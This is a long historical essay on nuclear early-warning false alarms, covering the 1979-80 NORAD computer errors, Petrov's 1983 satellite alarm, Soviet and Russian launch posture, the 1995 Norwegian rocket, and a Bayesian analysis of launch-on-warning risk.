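Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, told the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoir. William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

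Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, so in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but other accounts disagree about the hour, which may have come from Gates's story. Kimball instead dates the call to 3 June 1980. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the displays at Strategic Air Command showed 200 missiles, then 2,020, close to the numbers Gates remembered.

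June 1980 is the better match for the story that Brzezinski nearly called Carter, but an imperfect one. Duty officers doubted the June warning within minutes, so it is hard to see how Brzezinski could have come so close to calling the president. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference call "last night" and found it eerie. If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he usually did after such calls, that would be an odd thing to tell a man he had woken three times.

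Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that the Pentagon phoned him at 4 a.m. on 3 October because a west-coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes him wondering how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's account, and the two men may have merged several incidents over the years.

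### The chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the device that prepared the messages for transmission began to fail. It randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and different command posts received different numbers.

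Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the results to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Both readings disappeared before anyone could react. The next alarm, on 3 June, lasted more than half an hour.

| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
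|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two submarine missiles at Strategic Air Command, soon rising to 200 | Officers telephoned NORAD, which saw nothing |
| Under 2 | The same attack | Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started engines |
| Next few minutes | The display cleared | Crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern radars | Crews stayed aboard |
| 12 | 200 missiles at the Pentagon | The duty officer convened a missile display conference |
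| Soon after | 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed | He raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 to 33 | No threat | The conference and the bomber alert ended |

NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because they received their data by another route. This helped its officers judge that there was no attack, but they could not see what NORAD was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

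The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the episode and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference automatically triggered other actions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post also taxied into position.

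NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. After the earlier alarm, engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it did not work, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer. In July Brown wrote to Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

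In his first report after the June alarms, Brown wrote that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

A week later, Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, recommended a more soothing message for the public, that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was no chance of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. He had better grounds for defending the bomber alerts. In the 1950s and 1960s some bombers had always been in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so their crews had to get ready at any sign of missiles, however doubtful.

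### How often officers had to decide

Most alarms in those years never reached the newspapers. Hart and Goldwater published the official count.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, duty officers held about 12 routine conferences a day and considered a possible attack on North America every two or three days. Many alarms came from natural heat sources that resembled a missile's plume. Designers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a real launch. False data from computers and communications equipment were much rarer. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that such data appeared two or three times a year, but nobody had kept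 records before June 1980.

The falling rocket body, the simulated attack and the chip failure of 3 June prompted three of the four threat assessment conferences. The fourth followed a real launch. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on the evening of 14 March, and that the possible paths of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes after the conference began, officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

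Even the number of serious alarms is uncertain. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, listed another threat assessment conference on 6 June in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Odom's White House note from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), put the response below that level. He is probably right, since Brown also mentioned only a missile display conference. Threat assessment conferences had been called before 1979 too. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) described one in June 1978, caused by a mistake in a radar's computer, that was already the third that year.

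### The repairs

NORAD's most direct remedy for the chip fault was to change its test messages from blank attack warnings to a format with no space for missile numbers. New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and a new screen showed NORAD's officers what they were sending. An alarm sounded if a real warning went out. The command posts also kept a voice line open to quickly identify a false display.

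Strategic Air Command also changed its own rules. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them.

To prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm, the Air Force built a copy of the 427M system in Colorado Springs, outside the mountain, where engineers could test software without using the live computers. The $16 million facility was essentially the separate test system that NORAD had been unable to get before the alarm. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the facility began work on 29 September 1980, with full operation planned for the following March.

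These measures dealt with known faults in a system that had deeper problems. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in 427M. It blamed years of delay on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers that were poorly suited to immediate warning. Cheyenne Mountain also lacked a power supply that could keep the computers running through an interruption. GAO's 1985 report *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the false reports but that false reports still occurred.

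### Two sensors and one computer

In both November and June, the satellites and radars worked correctly and reported no missiles. The false attack came from errors in the computers that combined the sensors' data or distributed the results. The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree therefore protected the country only because officers checked what the sensors themselves were reporting. An officer who relied on the combined display would have mistaken one computer's output for agreement between two kinds of sensor.

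A test scenario is especially dangerous because programmers write it to resemble a complete attack, so its satellite detections and radar tracks can agree perfectly. The random twos in the false alarms of June 1980 were much easier to disbelieve.

Checking the sensors was also harder for some attacks than for others. Strategic Air Command received the satellite data directly, but it received the northern radars' data only through NORAD. For an attack by land-based missiles, the second half of the two-sensor check therefore depended on the computers that had failed. Wright notes that in November the warning center was in contact with the radar sites, which confirmed that they saw no attack. Without that contact, the officers would have had less evidence for judging whether the warning was real.

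Checking a sensor's own report does not help when the sensor is wrong. Anyone who called the site whose radar had misidentified a falling rocket body would have received the same false report. A safe procedure needs both a different kind of sensor to catch such errors and data that bypass the central computer to catch faults there.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are consistent with McDonnell Douglas's 1971 estimate that the chance of the sensors themselves making matching errors was "infinitesimal". But its analysts also took this as a reason to think that people exaggerated the danger of a false alarm starting a war. That does not follow if one computer can display a false attack with all the supporting evidence.

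The analysts also argued that a serious attacker would have to hit bomber bases and command centers in the first few minutes, so nuclear explosions on or over the United States would confirm the warning before any Minuteman could be launched. This check would have exposed the false alarms, including the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed on 3 June. But a president who waits for an explosion is no longer launching on warning, and the explosion may destroy his means of giving the order.

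### Good judgment or good luck

Brown concluded after November that the system had worked, because people had overridden a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater agreed about the June alarms, writing that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. They reasoned that senior civilians and officers would have had to make many more decisions between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. The record strongly supports them. Officers in different places noticed the errors within a few minutes, and no alarm reached the stage at which the president would have joined the call.

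GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Wright attributes the outcome partly to luck and to the low tension of November 1979, which made officers skeptical from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the result could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if a serious dispute with Moscow had put officials on edge. The Kuril launch came only eight days after the switch error in Australia, so the coincidence he described is plausible.

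Low tension cannot fully explain why officers rejected the false warnings. They rejected them quickly even in June 1980, when the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse. But the June data were nonsense, and neither year's alarms came during a direct military confrontation, when officers might have expected an attack. The trained people on duty could reject a warning that working sensors contradicted, but they never had to reject one that a sensor seemed to support.

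The time needed to check a warning is a further reason for caution. The November conference took almost six minutes to dismiss the attack, and NORAD's formal assessment took eight. That would have used up most or all of the time a president has after radar confirms an attack by land-based missiles, and the November display also included submarine missiles, which can arrive sooner. Officers could take those minutes to check because nobody was yet waiting to launch. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after officers had rejected the June data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false information.

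The alerts might also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. A defense official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

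## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and Moscow's launch posture

When that official spoke in June 1980, no Soviet satellite was in position to watch the American missile fields. Podvig (2002) reconstructed the satellites' orbits in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* and found that until early 1981 they could probably see only test launches in California. The completed system formally entered service in December 1982. On 26 September 1983, it reported that the United States had launched five missiles.

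Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist in his country's nuclear forces, disputes the usual account that a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war that night by judging the report false. He thinks Soviet leaders would not have fired even if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### Looking past the edge of the Earth

The Soviet Oko warning satellites flew long, narrow orbits that climbed from about 600 kilometers above the Earth to 39,700 and back twice a day. Near the top, each satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, past the edge of the Earth, so a missile that had climbed high enough appeared as a hot point against black space. Each satellite had the right angle for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four.

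Soviet designers chose a low viewing angle partly because their infrared sensors were not good enough for a satellite looking straight down, which has to pick out a missile against sunlit clouds and ground. There was also a practical reason: a satellite in geostationary orbit directly south of the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory. The designers deliberately did not cover submarine-launched missiles, because Soviet planners did not think those missiles alone could seriously threaten their strategic forces.

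The designers knew that sunlight, either direct or reflected from clouds, could blind a satellite. The low viewing angle was supposed to help, because light from the clouds would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared. The designers also planned for nine satellites in separate orbits, so that several could watch the same area from different directions. Only seven were working in September 1983. Each could watch for six hours a day, so on average fewer than two were watching at any moment.

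The satellites were also unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 had blown up this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983.

### Five missiles from Montana

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the satellite control center south of Moscow when the alarm sounded shortly after midnight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the site of a large missile field, was on a line between it and the sun. High clouds probably lay over the base. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the angles let these clouds act as mirrors,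 and at their height there was less air to absorb the reflected light. The satellite's sensors received a bright infrared signal much like a missile's plume.

The computer first reported one launch, then several more as other clouds reflected the light. In an interview reprinted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), Petrov remembered the word "Start" flashing on a panel and 15 seconds of shock among the crew. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew then checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, and that the satellite images available to them did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the higher command post that the alarm was false.

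He had several reasons. Relations with Washington were tense, but he thought an attack out of the blue unlikely. He expected an American attack to be massive, and did not believe anyone would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, also quotes him as saying he had "a funny feeling in my gut."

Petrov sensibly doubted the alarm because it showed so few missiles, but that number depended on the weather. If more clouds had reflected sunlight, the computer would have shown a larger attack, and he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubting it.

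Soviet radars could not immediately confirm or rule out an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that radars would give at most 15 minutes of warning and satellites perhaps 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes after an apparent launch, then, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. The radars did show nothing unusual, according to Physics Today, but the officer had to report within minutes and could not wait for that evidence.

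A high-level commission later blamed the software, which had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov's superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the system had gone into service too soon.

Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union put a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, where it could watch the missile fields from a second angle. Forden and colleagues connect this satellite with the false alarm. The alarm may have sped up the launch, but it cannot have been the original reason for it, because Podvig's history shows that Moscow had registered the orbital position in 1981.

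### What a report of an attack would have started

Petrov's superiors knew of the alarm, although some versions of the story suggest he kept it from them. Podvig thinks the computer's warning went automatically all the way up to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were all above his. Forden and colleagues note that, by Petrov's account, the General Staff seems to have been telephoning him for more information.

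If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have called a conference that almost certainly included the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could have agreed to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command enabled the Soviet missile system to carry out a launch order, which it was physically unable to do in peacetime, but did not itself launch any missiles. Before the leaders decided whether to order a launch, the General Staff would have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which would not have come in September 1983 because the alarm was false.

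Podvig learned much of this from Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet strategic weapons programs since the 1960s. Khromov wrote corrections in a copy of a book that Podvig had edited, and Podvig published two of them on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). In them, Khromov distinguishes three kinds of strike.

| Soviet term | Literal meaning | When the missiles leave |
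|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Meeting strike | Before any warhead lands |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Reply-meeting strike | After the first explosions, while the attack continues |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | Reply strike | After the attack |

Only the meeting strike is launch on warning. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on it, and leaders could order a reply-meeting strike only after the first explosions on Soviet soil. Writers often translate "reply-meeting strike" as "launch on warning", which Podvig considers a mistake. Some of the dispute over Soviet posture may therefore come from translation. An officer who told a Western interviewer about plans for a reply-meeting strike could easily have seemed to confirm that Moscow would fire on warning.

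Soviet decisions from the period support Khromov. In the late 1960s rival missile designers argued over strategy in a bitter dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by rejecting launch on warning and recommending ride-out. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet planners also set fairly modest requirements for the weapons that survived. In one document, they assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

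Geography made launch on warning harder for Moscow than for Washington. The Soviet Union had no forward radars like the American ones in Greenland and Britain, so leaders who insisted on radar confirmation would have received it late. Satellites could warn them of a possible attack earlier, but would not have sped up radar confirmation.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for the reply-meeting strike by hardening its missiles to fly through nuclear explosions. Khromov said this cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Moscow would have had less reason to pay for it if it expected to launch its missiles before the first explosion. This is not conclusive evidence that Moscow expected to launch after explosions had begun, because the same protection would help missiles launched on warning get through a pindown.

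A false alarm in January 1978 provides a better test of Moscow's launch posture than the 1983 one. The commander of a radar site in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked, so he ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated missile attack from China appeared at every higher command center, including the General Staff's. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had started the launch procedure. RAND estimated that Minuteman crews would need seven minutes to get their missiles to safety. If Soviet crews were no faster, a government determined to fire before impact would already have had to give the order.

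### The case for an early Soviet launch

Blair, the former Minuteman officer, held that early launch became central to Soviet planning. *Strategic Command and Control*, a Federation of American Scientists reference page, likewise describes the Soviet command system as built on launch on warning. It says that Russia kept this posture and that Russian commanders were ready to obtain authority to use nuclear weapons within ten minutes.

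Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, explains why almost all Western observers concluded that Soviet forces were meant for early use, as they looked to be. In the 1970s Moscow invested heavily in land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were valuable targets and vulnerable to attack. By the end of the decade it had also built warning radars and launched satellites. These investments seemed to make little sense unless Moscow planned to launch the missiles early.

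The missiles had also become much faster to fire. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood on duty without their warheads, which a separate organization kept in storage. From the second half of the 1960s, missiles in silos carried their warheads. Podvig accepts that Russia, like the United States, can launch within minutes.

Podvig once took something close to the usual view. In 1994, his paper *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system* described launch on warning as an important part of both countries' deterrence policies. He later concluded that American debates had shaped the terms he and his colleagues used. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who worked on nuclear strategy, kept the usual view. Dvorkin (2015) listed launch on warning among the three types of strike that emerged from the Cold War, and saw no reason to think that current strategies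 had dropped any of them.

Most of this evidence shows that the Soviet Union could launch quickly. It is weaker evidence that leaders planned to launch before a warhead exploded. Even the ten-minute figure is consistent with a plan to wait for an explosion, because leaders would still have needed to send the preliminary command before the warheads arrived.

Podvig's evidence is more directly about the procedure, but it comes from very few people. He acknowledges that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also concedes that the command system technically allowed a launch on warning. When a reader of his website asked whether a general secretary could have skipped the preliminary command and ordered a launch, Podvig replied that everyone had to go through the same steps and that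 the general secretary could not act alone. His answer rules out a hasty order by one man, but a group of frightened leaders could still have sent the preliminary command and then decided that waiting for an explosion was too dangerous.

On balance, the evidence supports Podvig's account of what Soviet officers expected to do, but leaves more doubt about what their leaders might have done. In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he wrote that higher command posts would certainly have recognized the alarm as false, but that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. The second claim is safer. A war would have required several command posts to believe in a five-missile attack that the radars had not detected, and the leaders then to abandon their own procedure. This was very unlikely, and Petrov's report made it even less likely. Under a posture like the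 one Blair described, the same mistakes at the command posts would have been enough to start a war.

### The autumn of 1983

Soviet leaders were unusually frightened that year. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. Andropov, who was leading the country by the time of Petrov's alarm, told a West German politician in January 1983 that the Pershing II missiles NATO planned to deploy in Europe could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. On 1 September, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations worsened further.

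In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the use of nuclear weapons. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, later said that his unit and others went on combat alert, although he never came close to launching. Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov complained afterwards that it was becoming hard to tell NATO's exercises from real preparations for war.

These fears did not necessarily mean that Moscow would launch on warning. The KGB was looking for signs of preparations for an attack. Such signs could have led Soviet leaders to strike first without any satellite alarm, which would have been pre-emption on strategic warning. The National Security Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent during Able Archer.

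The tension still matters for judging the September alarm because it affects how readily people would have believed it. Podvig explains that the Soviet military expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, with hours or days in which to raise the alert level. Petrov likewise doubted an attack that came without such a period. Six weeks later, with missile units on combat alert, an officer in Petrov's position could not have dismissed a warning so easily on those grounds. The sun would no longer have been in the right place to cause the same error, but the system had many other faults.

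### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

A plan to wait for explosions before retaliating is weak because the first ones might kill the leaders or cut their communications. American officials had found the same weakness in their own command system in 1981, and the six-minute flight time that Andropov cited for the Pershing II gave Soviet leaders a similar reason to worry. A leader who believes that his death will prevent retaliation has a strong motive to launch while he still can.

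The Soviets made sure that a reserve command post could order a launch if the leadership could not. The preliminary command would authorize the post to do so, provided that it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the political leadership and the General Staff's central post had been lost. A communications system called Perimeter could then relay the order using special missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch command to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

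Perimeter entered service only in 1985, so Soviet leaders could not rely on it during Petrov's alarm in 1983. Once it was in service, they no longer had to choose between firing on a doubtful warning and perhaps never firing at all. They could send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the missiles would not launch. If it was true, the reserve post could still retaliate, even though the leaders might be dead.

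This arrangement was often called the Dead Hand, which suggests a machine firing by itself. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode that they would have switched on in a crisis after telling the United States. Podvig reports that the idea never had enough support, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

The arrangement could reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders only if they trusted it, and could deter the United States from attacking Moscow only if Washington knew about it. The Soviet government did not try to explain its procedures. American planners saw that the Soviets had large, vulnerable missiles and good reasons to fire them early, and had little way of knowing that they intended to wait.

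Russia still has the Dead Hand system. In September 2026 several news organizations investigated Kosvinsky Kamen, a command bunker in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presented the bunker's modernization as a revival of the Dead Hand. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) replied that Russia had never switched the system off. He agreed that the bunker had recently received a major upgrade, but he saw no sign that the principles of Russian command had changed, and he considered survivable command posts a normal part of running a nuclear force.

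### Russia's stated policy and its sensors

Later statements by Russian leaders sound much more like launch on warning. In 2018 President Putin described how Russia would respond to a nuclear attack, saying the aggressors would "simply perish". Podvig thought the scenario looked like launch on warning but took it with "a pinch of salt" because the system still could not give leaders enough time to decide.

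The government went further in its official policy. In 2020 it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking the territories" of Russia "and (or) its allies". In November 2024 it added a similar condition for reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", once these cross the Russian border. The 2020 wording does not mention waiting for an explosion. Podvig agrees that the texts clearly allow a launch based on warning data alone. He suspects they may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, much as American presidents intended with their own policy, and believes the underlying procedure has probably stayed the same.

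He may be right, but his argument from geography has weakened as Russia's sensors have improved. In 2003 he thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to warn of a missile attack. By 2026, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, Russia had 11 modern Voronezh radars operating at eight sites. They are still on Russian territory, so they can't detect approaching warheads as early as forward radars could, but they have filled many of the old gaps.

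The satellites are in a more doubtful state. In 2015 Russia began launching a new type, called Tundra, which can detect a missile against the Earth's surface and so can watch the oceans as well as the American silos. Russia has launched six. Four could cover all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

In late December 2025, Podvig reported on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) that perhaps only one satellite was still working, because the others had stopped making their regular orbit corrections. He partly withdrew this days later in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), after the astronomer Jonathan McDowell pointed out that the four newest satellites were still roughly in position and Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, picked up normal transmissions. Tilley also noticed that all four had begun drifting west at about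 the same time, which looked more like a planned move than four separate failures. Podvig then accepted that four might be working, but thought their orbits did not look healthy.

Russia has gone without satellite warning before. In May 2001 a fire at the control center where Petrov had worked cut contact with all four warning satellites then in orbit, and the outage lasted almost four months. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* records that Russia had again lost all its warning satellites by February 2015, nine months before the first Tundra satellite was launched. Without satellites, a Russian leader who wanted to launch on warning would have had to rely on radar alone.

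## The 1995 Norwegian rocket and the risk of a mistaken launch

The best-known Russian alarm since the Cold War came from radar. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights over Svalbard. According to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, the rocket flew north and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine.

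In 1983 Petrov doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. That reasoning was less useful in 1995, because Russian officers thought an American attack might begin with a single missile that would explode high above the country and blind the warning radars before the main force arrived.

Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says the notice never reached the warning crews. According to a later Russian newspaper account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

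President Boris Yeltsin soon announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He said it had immediately connected him with the defense minister and the generals he needed, and that they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". The accounts in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) disagree about how dangerous this was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the warning had reached the briefcase but wrote that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the launch crews.

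Podvig doubts that the alarm went beyond the early-warning army's command center. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya had embarrassed the Russian military, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The early-warning forces were also resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, and a dramatic alarm made them look useful. Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten.

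The idea that the scene was staged is only a conjecture, but other evidence also suggests that Russia was not close to launching. Sokov, who believed the briefcase was active, described a brief alert that did not reach the missile bases. Officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that they soon saw the rocket heading for Spitsbergen, away from Russia. If Podvig and Khromov are right about Russian procedure, the leaders would also have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Cirincione's claim about the generals' advice has much weaker support, since he offered it only as a belief.

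The 1995 alarm also differed from the American computer failures and from Petrov's false alarm, which was caused by sunlit clouds, because the radar had detected a real, large rocket in flight. A satellite watching northern Norway would have detected its plume, but agreement between the two sensors would have confirmed only that the rocket existed. In War on the Rocks, Montoya and Kemp point out that neither kind of sensor can detect whether a missile carries an armed warhead. Russia has tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps some of its nuclear missiles in silos.

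### How likely an alarm is to mean an attack

Anyone who receives a warning has to combine it with what he already believed about the chance of war. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(alarm) is the total chance of an alarm, whether from a real attack or from an error.

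Suppose that a serious false alarm comes once a decade, or on one day in 3,650, and that the sensors never miss a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then after an alarm it is:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000274) ≈ 0.004

The alarm has made an attack thousands of times more likely, yet the probability is still only about 0.4 percent. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand. The same alarm from the same sensors then gives:

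0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000274) ≈ 0.785

The chance of an attack is now about 78.5 percent. Officers may therefore be reasoning correctly when they dismiss an alarm in peacetime but believe an identical one in a crisis. But a leader who launched on every crisis alarm of this kind would still be responding to a false alarm more than one time in five.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody knows. If the true chance of an attack on that crisis day was one in 10,000, the alarm would raise it to only 27 percent. A frightened leader who overestimated the initial chance tenfold would think an attack very likely when the alarm was probably false.

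American procedures once made a mistaken launch more likely in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's account of how NORAD judged warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already point to war, so a positive sign from a single sensor could be enough. The rule reasonably took the crisis into account, but it removed the need for a second sensor when leaders were most likely to act on a warning.

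Intelligence about the other side may not be independent of the alarm either. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, points out that a country whose false alarm set off a chain of alerts could take the other side's response as confirmation of the alarm.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that when a satellite gives a false alarm, a radar wrongly shows a matching attack only one time in a thousand. On an ordinary day, a satellite alarm confirmed by radar then has about a 78.5 percent probability of being a real attack. Radar confirmation raises the probability as much as moving from an ordinary day to a crisis does.

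Suppose one in ten satellite false alarms comes from a fault that also puts false tracks on the radar display, as a simulated attack running on a shared computer could. The probability of an attack then falls from 78.5 percent to 3.5 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Radar agrees, independent errors | 78.5% | 99.97% |
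| Radar agrees, one false alarm in ten shared | 3.5% | 97% |
| Radar should see the missiles but does not | 0.004% | 3.5% |

The last row assumes that the radar would miss a real attack one time in a hundred. If the radar detects nothing when missiles should be in view, the probability that even a crisis alarm is real falls from 78.5 percent to 3.5 percent. Officers used this kind of evidence to reject the false displays in 1979 and 1980. It could not help Petrov because it is available only after the missiles should have come into view.

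The high percentages in the table's crisis column can be misleading on their own. With a shared fault, a confirmed alarm during a crisis still has an almost 3 percent chance of being false. That would be excellent for most warning systems, but a nuclear attack launched in response to this alarm cannot be recalled.

### When launching early is worth the risk

A probability of attack does not by itself settle whether to adopt the posture, because a state can often retaliate later. The policy is worth having only if the wars it prevents outweigh those it starts. In yearly terms:

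*D* × *C*ₐ > *r* × *q* × *C*ₘ

*D* is how much the posture lowers the yearly chance of an attack, and *C*ₐ is the harm from that attack. On the other side, *r* is the number of serious false alarms a year, *q* is the chance that the leader launches on one, and *C*ₘ is the harm from a mistaken launch.

For example, suppose that a state would otherwise face a 1-in-500 chance of a disarming strike each year and that launch on warning halves it. *D* is then 1 in 1,000. Serious false alarms reach the leader once a decade, so *r* is 0.1, and the two kinds of war are equally costly. The break-even value of *q* is:

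0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01

Launch on warning makes the state safer only if its leader would launch on fewer than 1 in 100 serious false alarms. If the original risk of attack was 1 in 5,000, that limit would be 1 in 1,000.

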